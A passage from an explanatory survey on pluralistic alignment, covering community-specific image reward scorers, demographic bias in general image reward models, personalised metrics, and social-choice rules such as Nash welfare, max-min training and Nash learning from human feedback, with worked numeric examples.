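With so few test images, some of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers checked this with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test images at random and compares two metrics on each draw. The gains over Phi-4 without fine-tuning were 0.28, 0.40 and 0.50, all significant. The gains over LLaVAScore were 0.07, 0.15 and 0.16, with p-values of 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. Because making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the usual threshold of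 0.05 to 0.017. None of the gains over LLaVAScore was significant at that threshold. In the blind community, the strongest general metric was CAIRE rather than LLaVAScore, and it was only 0.05 behind the community's scorer.

Fine-tuning on a lead's ratings clearly improved the model. The fine-tuned model also appeared to beat the best general metric in all three communities, but the evidence for this is weak.

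The experiment also has no baseline scorer trained on all three communities' ratings together, which is the comparison that matters most for choosing between separate and aggregate objectives. Part of the gain may come from faults that every lead dislikes, such as implausible assistive devices, and a pooled scorer could learn those too. The two dwarfism communities share their test prompts, so a simple check would be to test each one's scorer on the other's ratings.

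The lead's own consistency limits how closely any scorer can match their ratings. The blind community's lead rated some images again six months later. The two rounds had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.24 between the lead and the scorer. This version of Cohen's kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A scorer could exceed 0.54, because that figure reflects noise in both rounds of ratings. Under the usual model of measurement error, a perfect predictor of the lead's stable opinion could reach a correlation of about 0.73 (the square root of 0.54) with one round.

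Several of the changed ratings went down because the lead noticed a fault the second time, such as an inappropriate use of a cane. A scorer trained on the first round would apply the earlier, more lenient standard.

Each community's lead supplied both its training and its test ratings, so a scorer could do well on this test even if other members disagreed with the lead.

### Filtering images with the scores

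The researchers also used the scorers to filter images, keeping those with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. An image counted as good if the lead rated it 4 or 5 and as bad if the rating was 1 or 2. Phi-4 without fine-tuning kept 95–100% of images whatever their quality. The community scorers kept only 20–50% of the bad images and 69–90% of the good ones. In a batch with equal numbers of good and bad images, those rates would raise the share of good ones from 50% to between 58% and 82%.

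The reduction in bad images was significant in all three communities, and the loss of good images was significant in two. A model that keeps nearly everything is a weak comparison, since any strict filter would remove more bad images. The scorers also kept good images at a higher rate than bad ones, which is more informative because a random filter would keep both at about the same rate.

The researchers did not train a generator on the scores. Training is a harder test of a scorer than filtering, because it searches for high-scoring images and so finds those the scorer overrates. With about 210 training ratings per community, a scorer may overrate many images.

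### What general image reward models favour

PickScore, ImageReward and HPS are general reward models that learn from large collections of human judgments about generated images. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether optimising images for these models' scores changes who appears in the pictures.

The researchers left three image generators unchanged and repeatedly adjusted each picture's random starting noise to raise its score. In one experiment, the prompts named a person's race and gender along with an ordinary activity, such as holding a phone. A classifier checked the pictures for sexual content before and after optimisation. With PickScore, the share it flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects.

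In another experiment, the prompts named an occupation but no race or gender. The researchers searched for noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender, such as an Asian woman for a doctor prompt, and then optimised the picture from that starting point. Of the pictures that began with a non-White person, 89.2% ended with a person classified as White when optimised with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches its prompt. Most pictures that began with a White person still showed a White person after optimisation.

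The reward models appear to contribute to this shift, because more of the non-White subjects kept their original classification when the researchers reversed the procedure to lower the score. Some of the shift may also come from the generators, which produce little diversity when a prompt doesn't specify race. The optimisation may have moved the pictures back toward that default.

Scores for existing pictures support this explanation. On sets of images that differ mainly in race or gender, HPS and ImageReward gave White people the highest average scores and Asian people the lowest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". For occupations, scores tended to be higher when the person pictured was of the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States.

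These experiments changed individual pictures without changing the generators. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, fine-tuned a video generator on several reward models and traced gender preferences to the human comparisons behind those models. In HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2.0, people choosing between an image of a man and an image of a woman favoured the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, they favoured the woman for 11 of 18 activities.

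The researchers measured each reward model's preference by subtracting its average score for women from its average score for men, in standard deviations. They then counted the men and women in videos made from prompts that did not state a gender. The last two rows of the table show reward models they trained to prefer one gender. The percentages are calculated from the balance scores the researchers report.

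| Reward model used for fine-tuning | Score for men minus score for women | Men among people shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The reward model's preference predicted the direction of the change but not its size. HPSv2.1, which slightly preferred women, moved the generator further than the reward model built to prefer them strongly.

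The results for ethnicity are less clear. Cai and colleagues distinguish seven groups and define their measure as a group's share of the people shown minus one seventh. Some of the published values are well below −1/7, which would require a negative share. The values add up to zero across the groups that appeared, so the calculation seems to have subtracted an equal share among those groups only. If so, White people made up 89% of those shown before fine-tuning, and 87%, 93% and 88% after fine-tuning on HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. Fine-tuning on HPSv2.1 would then have increased White overrepresentation, despite the apparent reduction in the published values.

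The two studies also differ on which ethnic groups HPS favours. Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 scored White people slightly below average in generated scenes of everyday activities, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked White people first in their matched images. The preference evidently depends on the images and prompts used to measure it.

A general score therefore already contains preferences about people, partly from whoever supplied the comparisons, and is not a neutral measure of quality that population-specific scores would bias. A defender of a single objective can reply that developers should correct the data instead of splitting it, and the model trained to prefer women shows that this can reduce an imbalance. But rebalancing works only when the developer knows what to count, so it would not have taught a scorer that a blind reader's hands belong on the braille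 display.

### Metrics for individual taste

A developer can also build a metric for each person. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images, with 15 people rating each image for aesthetic quality. Their model, PAMELA, predicts a person's rating from the image, its prompt, demographic information and a list of learned numbers that represents that person's taste. For someone new, PAMELA uses 15 of their ratings to find the five most similar people in the training data, then averages those people's numbers, giving closer matches more weight.

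For people it had not seen in training, PAMELA ordered 66.3% of image pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, the strongest general model tested. Even this small gap overstates the value of personalisation, because PAMELA was trained on ratings from the same project and HPSv3 was not.

Pairs on which two people disagree are a cleaner test. A single score can be right for only one of the two, so it gets 50%. PAMELA got 61.4% for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people. It learns something about individual taste, but for a new person with 15 ratings it does only slightly better than chance on the pairs where personalisation matters.

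Maerten and colleagues then used the scores to improve prompts. A language model proposed variations, and the researchers kept the one whose image scored best. Six people compared the resulting images without knowing how they had been made. The ratings below are on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 27-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons.

| Image | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the viewer | 1065 |
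| Optimised for another participant | 1038 |
| Original | 1016 |
| Optimised with HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised with Q-Align, a general quality score | 922 |

Of the 49-point gain over the original image, 22 points appeared when PAMELA had optimised the image for someone else, so nearly half of the improvement was not personal. The result supports developing a better general score as well as a personal one.

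Individual metrics avoid assigning people to groups, but they suit questions that each person can answer differently. The disability communities wanted a shared standard for how others depict them, and their leads agreed on one through discussion. Averaging members' individual preferences would leave out that discussion.

### The trade-off between bias and variance

Separate metrics remove the bias that comes from pooling people who disagree, but each has less data and so more random error. Suppose m groups each supply n ratings, and each scorer estimates p independent quantities, such as the weights on p features of an image. Let σ² be the variance of the random noise in a rating, and let δ² be the average squared difference between the group's true scores and the scores that pooling would converge to. For linear scorers fitted to the same images, the expected squared errors are

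own scorer: pσ² / n

pooled scorer: δ² + pσ² / (mn)

The pooled scorer has m times as much data, so its random error is smaller. However, no amount of data from the same mix of groups removes δ². The group's own scorer is more accurate when

n > (1 − 1/m) · pσ² / δ²

Suppose there are three groups, 20 features, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 point on the five-point scale. The table gives the expected squared error when a group's scores differ from the pooled scores by 0.1 or 0.3 points.

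| Ratings per group | Own scorer | Pooled, difference of 0.1 | Pooled, difference of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.400 | 0.143 | 0.223 |
| 210 | 0.095 | 0.042 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.097 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.093 |

A separate scorer breaks even with a pooled one at about 150 ratings if the difference is 0.3, and at about 1,330 if it is 0.1. With 210 ratings, the group should therefore have its own scorer in the first case but not in the second. A small population may have values that really are different and still get more accurate predictions from a pooled scorer, because it has too few ratings to show what the difference is.

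The formula does not apply directly to a fine-tuned model such as Phi-4. That model has billions of parameters, but earlier training has made many of them useful, so developers cannot determine p from the architecture and have to find the break-even point by experiment.

### Sharing features between groups

A developer need not choose between complete separation and complete pooling. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse a design in which everyone shares the same features but weights them differently. They describe it for individuals, but it applies equally to groups:

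r_u(x, y) = θ_u · ψ(x, y)

Here ψ(x, y) is a list of k features of the output, learned from everyone's comparisons, and θ_u contains group u's k weights. In an image scorer, the features might reflect how accurately the image shows an assistive device, whether other people are present, and the local setting, although learned features rarely have such clear meanings.

If the k shared features are weighted sums of d raw measurements, separate scorers for N groups need Nd parameters, while the shared design needs dk + Nk. With 50 groups, 1,000 measurements and 10 features, the shared design needs 10,500 parameters instead of 50,000. Adding a group then requires fitting only 10 weights on the existing features, which may be feasible with a few hundred ratings.

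With only three groups, the same design would need 10,030 parameters, compared with 3,000 for separate scorers. Sharing saves data only when there are many groups or the features come from another source. Park and colleagues' guarantee also requires the groups' weights to vary in all k directions, which is impossible with fewer than k groups.

Their main theorem bounds how much worse a person's trained policy can be than a chosen target policy under that person's true reward. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the data cover the target policy's outputs, the bound is the square root of

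k·C / (Nn) + (k + log N) / n

where n is the number of comparisons per group and C measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions. The first term comes from learning the shared features, so every group's data help to reduce it. The second comes from learning one group's weights, so a group with few comparisons still has a less reliable score.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards have this form. If the features omit something that only one population cares about, no choice of weights can account for it. Populations with unusual standards are the most likely to have this problem, because their comparisons have little influence on which features the model learns.

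The community-scorer researchers mention a related paper, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto et al., 2025), which also preserves individual differences within a reward model instead of merging them into one signal.

Park and colleagues also analyse clustering of the kind Chakraborty and colleagues use, with K reward functions. With K = 1 this is pooling, and with K = N everyone can have a separate function. Their bound has one term that grows with K, because each function is fitted to less data, and another that shrinks, because the people who share a function are more alike. They measure the remaining difference within a cluster by *label discrepancy*, the largest gap, across all allowed reward functions, between a function's average log-likelihood on a person's data and on the cluster's data.

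The error bound for clustering shrinks more slowly than the bound for shared features as data accumulate. Ignoring logarithms, halving the part that depends on n takes about 16 times as many comparisons for clustering and four times as many for shared features. Both bounds are upper limits, so clustering does not necessarily perform worse in practice. It is cheaper to deploy because the developer needs only K models.

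Another design is to train one scorer on everyone's data and include information about the population in its input. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) takes a similar approach for ten countries, including Brazil and Japan, using a single model to rate how well an image fits the cultural setting of its prompt. Because the prompts differ, the model can learn that a Chinese family dinner calls for chopsticks and a Hindu wedding for a sacred fire without averaging the two.

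The model picked the image that people had rated higher in 83.5% of test pairs, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore, the best existing metric tested. When the researchers removed a fixed instruction to consider matters such as etiquette and religious practice, the model's accuracy fell to 74.7%. The test was favourable to the new model because the researchers had excluded pairs with similar human ratings and had not tuned the other metrics to this kind of data. The test set was about 15% of 3,323 pairs. The researchers did not train a generator on the scores.

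This approach fails when the prompt does not show whose standard applies. The two dwarfism communities might rate the same picture of a politician at work differently, and a model that received only the picture and the prompt would average their ratings. Adding the community's name to the input would let the model distinguish between the two. The community scorers already receive a name and description, so a natural next experiment would be to train a single model on all three sets of ratings.

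### Deciding whether a group's data support its own metric

A developer can settle the question for a particular group by extending the earlier group-by-group check, which compares a pooled model with the group's own on held-out ratings:

1. **Hold back whole prompts.** Images made from one prompt resemble each other, so the developer should not use the same prompt for both training and testing.
2. **Check consistency.** Raters should repeat some of the items after a few weeks. If their two sets of answers barely agree, the question needs work before anyone trains a scorer on it.
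3. **Add more alternatives.** Besides the group's own scorer and the pooled one, the developer should train a scorer on everyone's ratings and then fine-tune it on the group's. A scorer trained on a different group's ratings shows whether two groups could share. The best general metric should be in the comparison too.
4. **Use enough test images.** Differences between good metrics are often small. In the blind community, a gain of 0.07 over LLaVAScore gave a p-value of 0.19. Assuming a two-sided test and a normal approximation, the same gain would have needed just over three times as many images to pass the corrected threshold.
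5. **Vary the amount of training data.** Repeating the training with a quarter, half and three quarters of the group's ratings shows whether more would help. For the community scorers, accuracy levelled off near 300 ratings, and the scorer was unreliable for a community that supplied fewer.

The results then point to one of these choices:

| Result on the group's test ratings | Choice |
|---|---|
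| The group's own scorer is clearly best | Give the group a separate metric |
| The pooled scorer with fine-tuning is best | Share most of the model and keep a part specific to the group |
| Another group's scorer does as well as the group's own | Merge the two groups for this purpose |
| The pooled scorer does as well as any other | Use the pooled scorer |
| The group's own scorer is behind but still improving with more data | Use the best shared scorer for now and collect more ratings |

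Before using the chosen metric to train a generator, the developer should also score sets of images that differ mainly in gender, ethnicity or age, as Abdel Magid and colleagues did. Some of the differences in score may be intended. A Kenyan organisation may reasonably want images of Kenyan classrooms to score higher, but it may not want those showing boys to score higher than those showing girls. The developer should ask the organisation's members which differences they want.

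## Combining several objectives into one target

An employment service that must apply the same rule to every applicant cannot give each population the answer that scores highest on its own metric. Even if the service has learned a separate metric for each population, it must combine them into one target.

Reasonable ways of combining objectives give different results even in a small case. For example, suppose group 1 makes up 80% of the population, group 2 makes up the other 20%, and there are three possible outputs. A is group 1's favourite, B is group 2's, and C is a compromise.

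| Output | Utility to group 1 (80%) | Utility to group 2 (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The policy π may always produce the same output or choose randomly among several, but the probabilities are the same for everyone. U_u(π) is group u's average utility under that policy.

The *weighted mean* rule maximises Σ_u w_u · U_u(π). A scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, B scores 0.20 and C scores 0.60, so the rule selects A. A mixture cannot score higher than A, because its score lies between the scores of its parts.

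*Weighted Nash welfare*, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of U_u(π)^(w_u) over all groups. A policy that leaves either group with nothing scores zero, which rules out producing A every time. If the policy produces A with probability a and C otherwise, group 1 gets 0.6 + 0.4a and group 2 gets 0.6(1 − a). Taking the logarithm of the product and setting its derivative to zero gives

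0.8 × 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4a) = 0.2 / (1 − a)

The solution is a = 0.5, so the rule mixes A and C equally. Adding any B would lower the product.

The *max-min rule* maximises the utility of the worst-off group. Under this rule, C is the best choice because it gives both groups 0.6, while an even mixture of A and B would give both 0.5.

A *maximal lottery* is a policy that no other policy beats on average when the population votes between their outputs. If people always vote for the output they prefer, A beats both B and C by 80% to 20%, and the maximal lottery puts all its probability on A. A pooled reward model, which ranks outputs by their Borda scores, also puts A first here.

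| Rule | Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Weighted Nash welfare | Half A, half C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Max-min | C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Maximal lottery | A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |

### When one group's scores change scale

The example assumes that a utility of 0.6 means the same for both groups. Learned scores are not guaranteed to satisfy this assumption, because comparisons don't determine a score's zero point or its scale relative to another group's scores. The next table shows the result of each rule if the developer multiplies all of group 2's scores by 5 or adds 0.5 to all of them.

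| Rule | Original scores | Group 2 × 5 | Group 2 + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | A | C | A |
| Weighted Nash welfare | Half A, half C | Half A, half C | A |
| Max-min | C | 71% A, 29% C | Half A, half C |
| Maximal lottery | A | A | A |

With the larger scores, the weighted mean is still 0.80 for A, but it rises to 0.48 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.08 for C and 1.00 for B. The choice switches from A to C when the multiplier passes 2.67 and from C to B when it passes 6. Adding a constant does not change the choice, because it raises every output's mean equally.

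Nash welfare has the opposite weakness. Multiplying a group's scores by 5 multiplies every policy's product by 5, so the chosen policy does not change. But adding 0.5 to the scores raises group 2's utility under A above zero, so A's product is no longer zero and group 2 loses its protection against that policy.

Max-min is sensitive to both changes and disadvantages the group with larger scores. After the multiplication, C appears to give group 2 a utility of 3, so group 1 looks worse off and the rule moves towards A. This lowers group 2's utility from 0.6 to 0.18 in its original units.

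The maximal lottery uses recorded votes, so rescaling a fitted score does not affect it. But if the members of group 2 really cared five times as much, their votes might also change. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with η = 1, A beats C in 55% of comparisons under the original utilities but in only 49% when group 2's utilities are five times as large, so the lottery would then choose C.

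Developers can put each group's scores on a range from 0 to 1, but this treats the distance between best and worst as equally important to every group. A group that hardly cares then counts as much as one with much at stake. Developers can instead measure each group's gain over the reference policy. If that policy produces A, B and C equally often, both groups start from 0.533, and Nash welfare applied to the gains chooses C 94% of the time. The choice of zero point is therefore part of the rule, and developers should report it as such.

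### Training on the worst-served group's score

Chakraborty and colleagues turned the max-min rule into a training method, MaxMin-RLHF. It maximises

min_u E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The method first learns a reward model for each group, using the clustering procedure described earlier. It then repeats these steps:

1. Estimate every group's average reward under the current policy.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
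3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

If the update helps one group enough, the other becomes the worst-served, and the next update uses that group's score. In the example, alternating between the groups amounts to training on the sum of their scores, which is 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C, so C gains.

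The penalised max-min policy is the exact solution for some weighted sum of the groups' scores. The optimisation determines the weights, which do not depend on group size. In the example, each weight is one half when the reference policy is even. The max-min policy then produces C 58% of the time and A and B 21% each at β = 0.1, and C 99% of the time at β = 0.02. Using the mean weighted by group shares of 80% and 20% would instead produce A 88% of the time at β = 0.1.

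Step 2 compares scores across groups, so it depends on where each reward model sets its zero, which is arbitrary. If group 2's reward model added 10 to every score, it would predict the same choices, but group 1 would always appear worst-served and the loop would train only on group 1's score. A similar problem arises when one group rates everything poorly, since the loop can keep training on that group's score even if the score barely improves.

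Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on three pairs of simulated groups, including the pair in which one group wanted answers for an elementary school student and the other wanted answers for a PhD student. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's standard, preferred the trained model to the original Tulu 2 model. The other rows show models trained on one pooled reward, with the first group outnumbering the second by the stated ratio.

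| Training | Pair 1, first | Pair 1, second | Pair 2, first | Pair 2, second | Pair 3, first | Pair 3, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

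MaxMin training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 pooled model, and the majority did no worse in all three pairs. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the separate reward models from evenly divided users, so the 1:1 model looks like the fairer comparison. In each pair, the group with the lower win rate under the 1:1 model gained 0.8 to 8.0 points under MaxMin training. With 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the experiment does not show that MaxMin training beats simply balancing the data. GPT-4 also supplied the preferences and judged the responses, which may have made the groups' standards easier to satisfy than people's would be.

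### Adding a common minimum

Developers can build a common minimum into the optimisation in two ways. The first is to forbid every output that breaks a rule, whatever its score, by requiring π(y|x) = 0. If C broke a rule, only A and B would remain. The weighted mean and the maximal lottery would still pick A, Nash welfare would choose A 80% of the time and B 20%, and max-min would choose each half the time.

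The other way is to guarantee each group a certain average utility, c:

maximise Σ_u w_u · U_u(π), subject to U_u(π) ≥ c for every group u

With c = 0.3, producing C half of the time and A the other half satisfies group 2 with the smallest drop in the weighted mean, from 0.80 to 0.70. Using B for 30% of outputs would also give group 2 its 0.3, but the mean would drop to 0.62. Raising c to 0.6 gives the max-min answer, and no policy can guarantee both groups more.

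The constraint can select a particular mixture of A and C, which changing the weights alone cannot do. As group 2's weight rises, the weighted mean is highest for A until that weight reaches two thirds of group 1's. At that point A, C and every mixture of them tie, and above it C scores highest. A KL penalty would smooth the jump from A to C.

This kind of guarantee applies to averages, so the half-and-half policy meets it even though half the time it produces the output that is worthless to group 2. A rule against threats or illegal discrimination therefore needs the first form.

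Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to handle such limits when each person's utility is a weighted sum of shared features. They consider a model that chooses between two options, and define its *impact* as

ψ = E[ α · (P − ½) ]

Here α is the difference between the two options' features, P is the model's probability of choosing the first option, and the average is over the pairs of options the model will be given in use. A person with feature weights θ_u gets welfare θ_u · ψ, relative to random choice.

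This welfare is linear in ψ, and the achievable impacts form a convex set with flat sides when there are finitely many kinds of choice. Limiting the harm to one group adds another linear constraint, so the developer can find the best remaining impact by linear programming and translate it back into model parameters. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive a family of such rules, with max-min as a special case, and illustrate them with human preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, language-model responses and trolley problems. The method depends on having features that capture what every group cares about, and this dependence is also the weak point of shared reward models.

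### The case for one aggregate objective

When everyone must get the same output, somebody has to trade one group's interests against another's. The best argument for doing so with a weighted mean is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He proved that if a society's ranking of risky prospects satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, and the society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then it must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

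Nash welfare breaks one of those axioms in the worked example. It scores A at 0, C at 0.60 and an even chance of either at 0.66, so it ranks the coin toss above both possible results. A defender can reply that giving group 2 a fair chance has value in itself, even if group 2 dislikes the result. The theorem does not account for that value, nor does it specify the weights or how to compare one group's utility with another's.

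An aggregate objective can even be better for every group when different people are in the minority on different questions. Suppose there are five groups of equal size, and each disagrees with the other four on one prompt in five. Always giving the majority's favourite yields an average score of 0.8 for each group, while always giving the compromise yields 0.6. Applying max-min to each prompt separately would therefore leave every group worse off, whereas applying it to averages over all prompts would select the majority's favourites. This argument fails for a group that is repeatedly outvoted on questions it cares about.

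Max-min can also greatly reduce the weighted mean, because it ignores how many people are in each group. If group 2 made up only 1% of the population, the rule would still select C, and the weighted mean would fall from 0.99 to 0.60. That drop may be justified when the 1% faces a serious loss, but less so when its members merely dislike the tone of an answer. A developer would have to know which case applied, and comparisons are poor evidence of how serious a loss is.

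Aggregation also has practical advantages. A pooled model uses all the data, requires no group labels, and prevents whoever defines the groups from gaining influence by splitting one population into several. If it achieved high average utility, these would be good reasons to keep it for shared decisions.

### What one comparison per person hides

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether pooled training achieves that. They borrow a measure from voting theory called *distortion*, the worst case, over all possible populations, of

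highest average utility any allowed policy could reach / average utility of the trained policy

A policy is allowed if it is within the same KL divergence of the reference policy. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 5 means that in some population the method gets only a fifth of the achievable utility. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their β is the choice sharpness, written here as η.

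Some loss is unavoidable because a choice shows little about how much the person cares. If η is 10, a person who values one output at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first in more than 99.99% of comparisons. Someone whose utilities differ by only 0.1 still picks their favourite 73% of the time. The second person cares a tenth as much, but their choices move the totals nearly half as far from an even split.

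Suppose 31.6% of people value output M at 1 and N at 0, while the other 68.4% value N at 0.1 and M at 0. Each output wins half of the comparisons, and more raters would only confirm that split. But M's average utility is 0.316, 4.6 times N's average of 0.068.

With many outputs like N and one like M, every pair can split evenly, and the data look the same whichever output is the valuable one. No method can then do better than guess. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

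(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many outputs. If the chance of choosing an output rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, this problem would disappear, because win rates would then reveal average differences exactly. The logistic curve flattens instead, so strong preferences count for less than their size.

When each person makes two or more comparisons, a method could in principle use the links between that person's answers. The same lower bound still applies to any method, including pooled RLHF, that gives an output at most an equal share of probability if it loses to every other output.

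Rules that protect the worst-off need more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot show which of two outputs an egalitarian rule should prefer, but two can be enough under mild structural conditions. They also describe getting information by asking people for the best of three outputs or recording how long they take to choose. A developer who intends to use Nash welfare or max-min should therefore settle on that rule before collecting the data.

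### Nash learning and preference cycles

Another limitation of pooled training is that a score can only rank outputs, and a population's majority votes may not form a consistent ranking. In the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, each voter's ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any score must contradict at least one of those majorities.

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) does not use the score. Developers fit a model that predicts how often people would prefer one output to another, and use it as the payoff in a game between two policies. Each policy is trained to produce outputs that people prefer to its opponent's, with the usual KL penalty on both policies. Developers search for an equilibrium by training the policy against versions of itself. With one prompt and no penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

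For three outputs in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins in the example are 1 vote for A over B, 3 for B over C, and 7 for C over A, so the lottery is 3/11 A, 7/11 B and 1/11 C. Against C, for example, the lottery gains 7/11 × 3 votes from B and loses 3/11 × 7 votes from A, which is a tie. The Borda count chose C for the same voters, but the lottery chooses C only 9% of the time.

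The lottery keeps a record of an unresolved disagreement, and exact copies of an output do not affect the result, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can. But because it chooses at random, an employment service that used it would give different rulings to applicants with identical circumstances. And when one output wins every vote, as A does in the 80/20 example, the output the minority prefers has no chance of being chosen.

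NLHF's guarantee on average utility has a short proof. At equilibrium, the trained policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every allowed policy, including π_best, the one with the highest average utility. Write U for average utility across the whole population. Because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, the trained policy's win rate against π_best satisfies

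0 ≤ win rate − ½ ≤ η · [ L · U(π_NLHF) − ℓ · U(π_best) ]

L is ¼, the slope of the logistic curve at zero. ℓ is (σ(η) − ½)/η, the curve's average slope from zero to η, the largest possible gap. Rearranging gives U(π_best)/U(π_NLHF) ≤ L/ℓ. The right-hand side equals the lower bound above, so no method can have a better worst case from one comparison per person.

Pooled RLHF without a KL penalty chooses the output with the highest Borda score. The corresponding proof uses the straight-line bound twice, so its guarantee is the square of the other one:

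| Choice sharpness η | Best possible guarantee, which NLHF achieves | Guarantee for pooled RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The last column gives upper limits, so the true worst case may be smaller. Gölz and colleagues show that when η is large, the worst case is at least about η, which is twice the figure for NLHF. If people choose noisily (η near 1), the two methods have nearly the same guarantee, so there is little to gain from switching.

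These guarantees apply to the population as a whole. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out that NLHF provides no guarantee for the groups within that population. They obtain a guarantee for each group only by letting the policy respond differently to different groups.

### How badly pooled training can fail, and a reply

The KL penalty, or an equivalent limit on how far the policy may move, can make pooled RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion can then grow exponentially with η. Their construction uses three outputs, here called X, Y and Z, and in the following version η is 10.

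| Output | Utility to 99.9% of people | Utility to 0.1% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0999 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.9990 |

X is about 100 times as good as Y on average, and people choose X over Y 73% of the time. However, Z appears 2,000 times as often as X or Y in the comparison data, so nearly everything the reward model learns about X and Y comes from comparisons with Z. Y wins about 10 in 10,000 of these because a few people like it very much, while X wins about 6. The fitted reward therefore ranks Y above X.

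This matters only when the policy cannot produce Z freely. Suppose the reference policy almost never produces Z and produces X and Y about equally often. The limit on divergence then keeps Z rare, so the policy can only shift between X and Y, and the scores rank those two wrongly. It moves to Y and gets about a hundredth of the utility it could have had. NLHF avoids this failure because it uses the direct votes between X and Y.

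Distortion can grow without limit if the two outputs in a comparison are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by applying the same Bradley-Terry fit to users' pairwise votes. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, which affects the pairs that people compare.

In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the outputs people compared and the outputs the reference policy produces, and is not a basic property of RLHF. They analyse a version with *reward clipping*, which limits how large the learned rewards can be. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows in proportion to η · B, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here B is an upper bound on the logarithm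 of the ratio between an output's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference policy.

When the two distributions match, they prove that distortion is at most proportional to η, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, as it is in the example with X, Y and Z.

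In the standard pipeline, the reference policy produces the answers that people compare, so the two distributions start out close. They drift apart when a developer reuses comparisons of another model's outputs or keeps only pairs that look informative. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting fresh comparisons of the current model's outputs. This is simpler than replacing RLHF, and the reply gives a good theoretical reason to try it first.

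The reply makes pooled RLHF look much safer as a way of raising average utility, at least when rewards are clipped and the data is well matched. Like the paper it answers, it is a worst-case analysis, so neither shows how much utility a typical deployed model loses. Both also measure success by average utility, so they don't help in choosing between the four rules. In the 80/20 example, a model that always produces A loses no average utility even though group 2 gets nothing.

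### Incentives to misreport

All of these rules assume that people report their judgments honestly. If the outcome matters to them, some may not.

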